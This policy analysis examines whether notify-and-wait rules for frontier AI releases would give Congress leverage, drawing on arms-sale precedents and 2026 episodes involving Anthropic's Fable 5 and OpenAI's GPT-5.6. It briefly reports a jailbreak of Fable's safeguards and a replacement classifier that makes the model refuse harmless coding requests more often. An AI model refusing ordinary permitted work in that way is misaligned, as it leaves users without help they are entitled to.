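# Notify-and-wait rules for frontier AI releases: does an objection window give legislators leverage?

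## What a notify-and-wait rule is and what would count as leverage

A notify-and-wait rule is a legal duty to tell a public body about a planned act and then wait a set time before doing it. The United States has such rules for large company mergers and major arms sales, and policymakers are now discussing related rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would tell the government about a planned release some weeks ahead, leaving time for objections. If only an executive agency can object, the rule adds to the president's power, but if elected legislators can, it may give Congress a say over individual releases that it does not have now.

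No federal statute yet imposes such a rule on AI releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. A voluntary scheme has existed since June 2026 under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

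The notification is the formal message that a release is coming. It starts the waiting period, during which the release may not go ahead. The objection window is the time in which a named body may object, and it usually covers the same days as the waiting period, but not always. According to *Arms Sales* (2026), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, legislators can still pass a law against an arms sale after the waiting period ends, up until the weapons are delivered.

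A notify-and-wait rule also has a default, which determines whether the release may go ahead if the period ends and nobody has acted. The default also determines who has to do the work. If the release may go ahead, the objector must gather information, decide and act before the deadline; otherwise, the developer must persuade somebody to approve it.

One proposal for federal AI rules centers on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could ship its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's staff and tools. Congress would have the same weakness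 with a 30-day window, and probably to a greater degree, because two chambers would have to act rather than one testing office. CAISI is also part of the executive branch, so notifying it would not inform legislators unless the statute required a copy for Congress.

### Between reporting and licensing

Without the wait, a notify-and-wait rule is only a reporting rule. The developer informs a public body, or the public at large, and carries on. Much recent AI law is of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes signs of a consensus, in US state bills among other places, on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will test for and manage dangerous capabilities. Reporting can embarrass a developer and supply evidence for later legislation, but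 it doesn't pause the release while people read the report.

Under a licensing rule, by contrast, the act is unlawful until an authority approves it, so it stays unlawful if the authority doesn't respond. OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The idea returned to Washington in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Of the three bills now pending, Hashim and colleagues describe only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime.

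A rule can shift from one of these categories to another more easily than the definitions suggest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a progression in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually might need approval. Training is the stage at which a developer builds the model, so these requirements would apply months earlier than ones tied to release. Government practice can also go further than the written law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration created a de facto licensing scheme in June 2026, when it effectively restricted one company's models and asked another to hold one back. An executive order issued the same month expressly disclaims any licensing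 requirement.

A notify-and-wait rule can also be reduced to a reporting requirement. In arms sales, the president can declare an emergency and proceed at once, in which case Congress still gets notice but there is no waiting period.

A statute can also combine the forms. When an American company sells weapons abroad directly, it needs an export license from the State Department, and above certain values the president must notify Congress 30 days before the department issues that license. The sale needs the department's explicit approval but can go ahead if Congress does nothing. A drafter who wants both expert approval and a role for legislators could copy this arrangement by placing a congressional window between an agency's approval of a model and its release.

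### How a frontier model reaches its users

"Release" can mean several different events. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. For a waiting period, these reduce to four stages.

- Internal use, or internal deployment. The developer's own staff work with the model, for instance to write software or to do research on its successor. Everything after this is external deployment.
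- Trusted partners. The developer admits a chosen group before anyone else. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems. As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported, selected private organizations got access and so, after negotiations with the White House, did the federal government, so that they could take precautions. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job of about 20 hours for human experts.
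- Access over the internet, usually paid. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, an interface by which other companies' software sends it requests. The model itself stays on servers under the developer's control.
- Published weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, and modify it, on their own machines.

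A developer may stop at any of these stages or skip one.

Only the publication of weights is strictly irreversible, because neither the developer nor a court can recall copies from other people's computers. At the other stages, the developer can switch the model off, restrict what it will do, or cut off particular users. But ending access does not undo what happened in the meantime. People will still know about a software flaw they found with the model's help, and a successor model that it helped to build will still exist. Reversal also gets harder as users accumulate. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats the scale of access as a separate factor because it affects how well anyone can manage risks and intervene once a system is out. A developer can withdraw a model from twenty partners by phoning each of them, but withdrawing one that thousands of businesses have built into their products is harder,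 both commercially and politically.

The effect of the 30-day wait therefore depends on the stage it precedes. Once weights are published, objections come too late to have any effect, so the wait is the last chance to object. Before paid access opens, the wait is the easiest time to object, but an objection on day 40 can still achieve something. Internal use is also difficult to address because outsiders may not know it has begun. The draft SAFE AI Act, another of the pending bills, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

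### Three American precedents

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a major arms sale 30 calendar days before concluding it, or 15 days before if the buyer is a NATO member or one of five other close partners. The president may then proceed unless Congress has passed a law blocking the sale.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must file with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait 30 days before closing the deal. The reviewing agency can extend the wait by demanding more information, known as a second request, but according to the FTC, permanently blocking the merger requires a court order.

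The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is an executive-branch committee, led by the Treasury secretary, that examines foreign investments for national security risks. It works mostly from voluntary filings and conducts a 45-day review, sometimes followed by a 45-day investigation. The president then has 15 days to prohibit the deal, while Congress receives an annual report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

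Of the three precedents, only the arms sales law lets legislators object, and it is also the only one that makes the executive wait rather than a private company. An AI rule with an objection window for Congress would make a company wait while legislators decided whether to object, which none of the precedents does. Mergers and foreign investments can show how companies behave during a waiting period, but only the arms sales record can show how legislators behave.

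Congress objects to an arms sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The president is therefore asked to sign a measure against the administration's own proposal. A president has no such stake in a private company's model and might sign a resolution against it. But if an agency had just examined the model and raised no objection, the resolution would be a rebuke to the administration, and the president would probably veto it, as with arms sales.

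### What would count as leverage

Leverage here means a change in what a developer or the executive does because legislators can act, whether or not they do. Without a window, Congress can already legislate against a dangerous release, within constitutional limits, but it may learn of the release on the same day as everyone else. A window adds warning and a period of days in which the release cannot happen. The rule gives legislators leverage only if these additions change behavior, which could happen through a formal block, bargaining over delay, or anticipation of what legislators might do.

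A formal block is the simplest form of leverage to recognize. It happens when Congress enacts a joint resolution against a particular release and the release does not take place, both of which anyone can check. By this measure the arms sales law has given legislators no leverage, since the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution. A resolution that passes both chambers but is defeated by a veto does not count as a block, although it may have some value as a threat.

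Legislators bargain over delay by offering to drop an objection, or to end the delay it causes, in exchange for changes. In arms sales, they usually do this through an informal hold, in which a committee leader asks the State Department to postpone the formal notification. The department generally complies by custom, though the law doesn't require it to. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* counts holds among the few practical tools Congress has over arms sales, and warns that the executive branch has begun to disregard the review process in which they occur.

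Showing that bargaining took place requires a dated sequence in which a legislator asks for something and the developer or the executive then changes the timing or content of the plan in a way that matches the request. One example is from 1986, when President Reagan decided to drop Stinger missiles from a Saudi arms package on the same day he vetoed a resolution against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), an earlier edition of the same report, gives the dates. With an AI model, the concession might be a later launch, a smaller first group of users, another round of tests, or a decision to keep the weights private.

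A delay alone is weak evidence that an objection window gave legislators leverage. Anthropic itself chose to keep Mythos from the general public, and the administration imposed the restrictions of June 2026. No legislative window existed at the time, but if one had, its supporters would have been tempted to credit it with both. Where an agency and Congress can object to the same release, Congress's leverage depends on whether the developer would have made the same concessions to the agency alone.

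Anticipation happens earliest and leaves the least evidence. The developer expects trouble in Congress and changes its plan before giving notice, so the plan legislators see contains nothing left to object to. The Congressional Research Service says only that Congress "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing certain arms sales. That caution seems right, since a sale that nobody proposed produces no notification to count. Merger review offers a similar case. The FTC notes that companies sometimes abandon a deal once they learn that the agency is likely to challenge it. Those companies have already filed, so this isn't strictly anticipation, but it does show firms acting on a forecast of an objection. However, they expect a lawsuit, which the agency can bring without anyone else's vote, and developers may fear a resolution in Congress much less.

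Two kinds of evidence could show anticipation in AI releases. One is testimony or internal documents in which a developer gives legislators' likely reaction as its reason for a change. The other is a shift in plans for models covered by the rule when it takes effect, without a similar shift for exempt models, or a further shift when a committee passes from a friendly chair to a hostile one. Some of these shifts will be avoidance. A developer that trims a model to just below the notification threshold has changed its plan because legislators can act, but whether they gain anything depends on whether the trimmed model is safer.

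## Pre-release review of frontier models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back two frontier models, one just after its release and one just before. No federal statute on AI releases existed, so officials relied on an export control letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. These two episodes, in which every official who objected worked for the president, are the closest the United States has to a record of what happens when the government objects to a frontier release.

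### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department had already announced agreements with frontier developers for voluntary testing of their models at CAISI before deployment. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have extended that arrangement. Under the leaked text, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

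Trump was due to sign on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had phoned the president that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump-aligned figures had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

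Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who supported the draft, accepted that the 90 days was a real drawback, because a company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't. They also noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, CAISI could have had six reviews running at once.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 with a shorter window of 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) mentions the change alongside the industry's complaints about overregulation.

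*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) does not create a notify-and-wait rule, even a voluntary one. It provides for access for "up to 30 days", so a company that offered three days would still have taken part. This access period comes before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public launch. It also names nobody who may object and attaches no consequence to a bad test result.

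The process applies only to "covered frontier models", which are those above a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check why the NSA director counted one model and not another. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

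Under the licensing disclaimer, which is unchanged from the May draft, nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. So the order creates no licensing power, but it doesn't take one away from an agency that already has it under another law. A later clause expressly preserves the authority that statutes give to departments. Commerce had such authority over exports and used it ten days later.

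Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order doesn't penalize developers for not participating. But they warn that a developer that stays out might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts or seeking to be selected as a trusted partner.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

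On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had told the US government about the planned date several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the weeks before launch, the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers had also helped to attack Fable's safeguards.

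In other words, Anthropic gave notice, and the executive had time to object. The objection came on Friday, June 12, three days after release. On the Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Friday then went as follows:

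- In the early hours, officials began talks with Anthropic that lasted for hours, and failed to persuade it to pull the model.
- At 1 p.m., by the account of an Anthropic source, the government phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal directive, as the company recorded that night in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
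- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

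The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, whether in the United States or abroad. It did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Even if both applied, a person who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, and BIS has traditionally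 treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a user who sends enough questions can train a copycat model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay finds this argument strained, since the same rules exempt software that a determined engineer could reverse engineer. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on June 23, partly on these grounds.

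It is harder to establish who decided, and on what evidence. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary BIS export licenses. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. That answer is in tension with Anthropic's June 30 statement that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

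Commerce lifted the license requirement in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a June 26 letter in which Lutnick let named organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the requirement, Lutnick lifted it for both models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 went back on general sale on July 1.

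Anthropic made two kinds of concession during those 18 days. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also makes Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests.

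It is doubtful that the public is safer as a result. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response did not seem to fit the report's contents. Anthropic had an obvious interest here, and it had shown Moussouris the report. The government may have had better evidence, but Lutnick's letter did not present any.

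### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but issued no legal order. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, after OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

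OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies instead of the open launch it had planned. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government approved each participant, but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to clear individual customers. It complained publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

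CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a public launch for July 9, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that the broad release took place that day. The limited phase had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI had already spent several weeks strengthening the model's protections before the preview, and reports of the 13 days mention only more testing and meetings, not a change to the model. The delay may have reassured officials without making the model any safer. It is still good evidence of leverage by the executive, by the standard of a dated request followed by a matching change of plan, because officials asked for a smaller first group of users and got one.

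### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Both companies were negotiating before the government had written its procedure. The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

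Officials took companies through the document the next day. Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It did not let people at the early-August meeting scan or photograph the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that companies had marked up an earlier draft and that the final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 briefing. Perhaps the companies had commented on a draft without seeing the final version.

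Secrecy has commercial effects, because a developer outside the briefings cannot plan its release around rules it hasn't read. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In June, administration officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

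Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. In September it narrowed the request to a few categories, including the framework's text and any records that identify its legal authority. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of four agencies that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the accompanying list of 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The government claimed several exemptions for that document, including the one for classified information. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September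 agreement with the group.

On September 29 the White House issued a further executive order together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the force is to carry out the accord with six frontier developers, and its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. It is unclear whether the force has asked any developer to delay or alter a release.

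### What Congress knew and could do

Congress had no formal part in any of this. The June order requires no notice or report to Congress. Neither Commerce's letter to Anthropic nor the White House's request to OpenAI needed legislators' consent. It is unclear whether any member of Congress had private warning of the June 12 letter.

The information legislators did get came late. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for members, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared on July 9, the day GPT-5.6 went on general release and more than a week after Fable's return. It said the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and the funding of several tasks unclear. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or if the review period proved too short. Its options for Congress included a federal requirement to test certain models before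 release.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Kessler at a budget hearing in mid-July. Representative Pramila Jayapal objected to ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The June order calls the program voluntary, but Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

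Members could bargain over BIS's enforcement budget. The bureau was requesting $301 million, up from $122 million, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine its policies more closely before funding more enforcement. But budget requests follow a yearly cycle. To overturn the June 12 letter directly, Congress would have had to pass a law within 18 days, with the president's signature or a veto-proof majority. No reported change of course by the administration or the companies in June can be traced to a legislator.

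By August, several senators had written to the administration for information about the framework. The exemptions the government used against Protect Democracy do not entitle it to withhold records from Congress, and a committee could subpoena those records. A subpoena would require a majority willing to confront the president, and Republicans held both chambers.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

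Critics say the administration built a licensing system while denying that it had one. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the government set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and have a say over when the public does, all without explicit authority from Congress. Conner also sees the export controls on Anthropic as a standing threat to every later developer. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the events told Axios the day after the shutdown.

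Officials have supplied some of the best evidence for this view. One told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The Miami Herald quotes Lutnick as writing in July that he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and giving approval is the role of a licensing authority.

The White House denies that it approves model releases. After reports that it had given GPT-5.6 a green light, an official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the reply in July, and it relies on the disclaimer in the June order.

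For 18 days, Anthropic's case was licensing in the strict sense for foreign users, so the general denial is wrong about it. OpenAI's case was not licensing, because the company could lawfully have launched on June 26 but held back over what officials might do next. It is uncertain how much the Anthropic letter contributed to that decision. Conner is sure that OpenAI took note of the letter, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so some delay might have happened anyway.

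The administration's defense is that it had to act quickly. Officials believed on June 12 that a publicly available model could help attackers, and an ordinary rulemaking takes months. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that nothing would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when officials first called. The administration also presented the block as temporary. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that it wanted the flaw fixed, the control lifted and Fable back on sale "as soon as possible". Even Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

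The need for speed justifies some kind of emergency power, but it is a much weaker justification for a letter without reasons or a framework that was still secret months after the emergency had passed. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure in the next AI cyber scare, and had argued that stability would have to come from Congress. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should hold the power and under what rules. The objections to how Commerce used it include free speech and due process.

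### The same releases under a 30-day window

If a statute had required developers to notify Congress 30 days before a general release, Anthropic would have given notice by May 10 for its June 9 launch. Legislators could have read the safety test results, which were favorable, and the window would have closed two days before Amazon called. Legislators can use an objection window to act only on problems that someone discovers while it is open. A longer window would have helped in this case only if Amazon's researchers, or others as skilled, had been attacking the safeguards during it. Drafters therefore have to decide whether anyone may reopen a release after the deadline, and developers will want assurance that it can't be done at any time with just a letter.

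GPT-5.6 fits the model better. The government had about a month of previews before June 26, roughly the length of the window, and then wanted 13 more days. Thirty days may be too short even for specialists, or officials may have focused on GPT-5.6 only when the launch was close. The lack of a finished procedure probably contributed to the delay. Legislators would have started with less technical knowledge than CAISI and would then have needed votes in two chambers.

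Neither case shows how a developer would react to an objection from Congress. Commerce could shut down a product within hours, and both companies knew it after June 12. A committee chair who asked for a delay could not have made a comparable threat. The two cases are also unusual because both models prompted the same worry about hacking, in the same month, under an administration that had been fighting Anthropic over military use of its technology since February. Another company might have resisted a milder president, or accepted a request more quickly if it was made under a published law with a fixed end date.

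The companies appear to want rules more than review by politicians. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" worked out with the administration. Neither proposed that legislators judge individual releases.

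## Deciding which AI releases must be notified

Because the June order's threshold is secret, neither a developer nor a member of Congress can tell in advance whether a new model is covered. A statute that makes companies wait needs a trigger they can apply themselves. If the trigger is too narrow, dangerous models will reach users without notice, and if it is too broad, legislators will get more notices than they can read. The main options for a trigger are the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured capability, and a planned change in who has access.

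### Training compute

Most American frontier AI laws and bills start from training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second nonstop, would take about 116 days to do that many. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), also counts the compute the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often on a small specialized data set.

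Before training begins, a developer can forecast how much compute it will use, so it knows early whether it will have to give notice. Outsiders can only estimate the amount, although a cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm the rough scale.

A compute threshold can become too broad as cheaper chips bring more ordinary models over it, or too narrow as better training methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which would solve only the first problem.

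Developers can also keep a model just below the compute threshold, much as companies can keep a merger below the reporting threshold. Or they can distill a small model from a larger one. SB 53 doesn't expressly add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators dropped that provision when they rewrote the law in March 2026.

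### Revenue or spending

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. A dollar threshold also becomes outdated fairly slowly as prices rise and the industry grows. But revenue measures only the developer's size, so the laws use it to decide how much a developer must report rather than which models are dangerous.

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California bill originally set it at $100 million, and the State Assembly's committee analysis lists the increase among changes made to address opposition. New York's threshold was $100 million in compute spending until the state adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

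Under the California and New York laws, every developer that trains a frontier model must publish a report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their risk assessments. A legislator might learn from a smaller developer's report which languages the model supports and when it will be released, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

A new company can also have billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act removed that exemption and set three tiers:

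- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A company that had spent $10 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. Splitting into several companies would do little to keep a developer in a lower tier, because the bill adds together the figures of affiliated companies.

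### Measured capability

A capability trigger comes closest to what legislators worry about. It could cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens and leave out a huge one that isn't. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, would direct the responsible secretary to give particular weight to a model's capabilities when setting thresholds for incident reports.

If notification depends on a model's capabilities, somebody has to test the model first. The developer usually does this, and it can get a lower score by testing without the tools or prompts that bring out the model's best performance. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that evaluators have no agreed methods for such triggers and would have to develop them with the companies whose models they test. The tests also go out of date once every new model passes them, or when a new danger appears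 that they don't cover. A developer may get its final results only days before launch, which is too late to start a 30-day wait without delaying the release.

If legislators leave the definition to an agency, settling it could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

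SB 53 already makes large developers publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, so a statute could require notice whenever a model crosses one. Developers would then have a reason to set their thresholds high, so this rule would work better alongside a compute trigger than in place of one.

### A planned change in access

Drafters could require notice before a developer changes how a model is distributed. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, distinguishes several methods, including open weights, hosted access and software that runs on the user's device. Such a rule would hardly become outdated, since publishing weights will mean the same thing in ten years. It would establish when a notice is due, but not which models are dangerous enough to need one.

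Anyone can verify a public launch, but previews for a few partners are harder to see and harder to define. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could use this exception by describing a commercial preview as an evaluation. A statute could make that harder by limiting the number of outside testers and barring the developer from charging them.

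An access trigger alone would also cover every small company's chatbot. The most workable rule would probably use compute to decide which models are covered and a change in access to decide when notice is due. It would allow models below the compute threshold to be added if tests show a dangerous capability.

### What existing laws require

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold and ties notice to training instead of release. None of these laws makes a developer wait after giving notice.

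| Law or bill | Status | Compute threshold | When notice is due | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Public report before or at release | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Public report before or at release | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; some duties start in 2028 | More than 10²⁶ | Public report before or at release | None |
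| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Not enacted | More than 10²⁶ | Public report before or at release | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will | None |

The FRONTIER Act's powers to review and block models are separate from this reporting duty. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three pending bills.

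The EU notice may arrive months before release, but it goes to the Commission, an executive body, not to the European Parliament. In the American states, the developer posts its report on its own website, so legislators see it when everyone else does. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these notices often come after release.

The FRONTIER Act gives elected legislators even less information than these public reports suggest. If a developer supplies a model under a confidentiality obligation for security reasons, it may send its report to the under secretary and delay publication. The bill gives Congress an annual report on safety incidents, with anonymized and combined details.

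The power to change a threshold also determines which models legislators hear about. By raising the compute line, the under secretary could end reports on a group of models without a vote in Congress. California's legislators kept more control by removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and instead telling the state's technology department to send them recommendations every year. A 2025 federal bill, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, goes further and requires a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition. This protects Congress's role, but a threshold that only Congress can change may stay out of date for years.

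### Updates and fine-tuned versions

Developers keep changing their models after release. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version", but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. The FRONTIER Act gives examples, such as adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model, and would give the under secretary 180 days to write detailed criteria.

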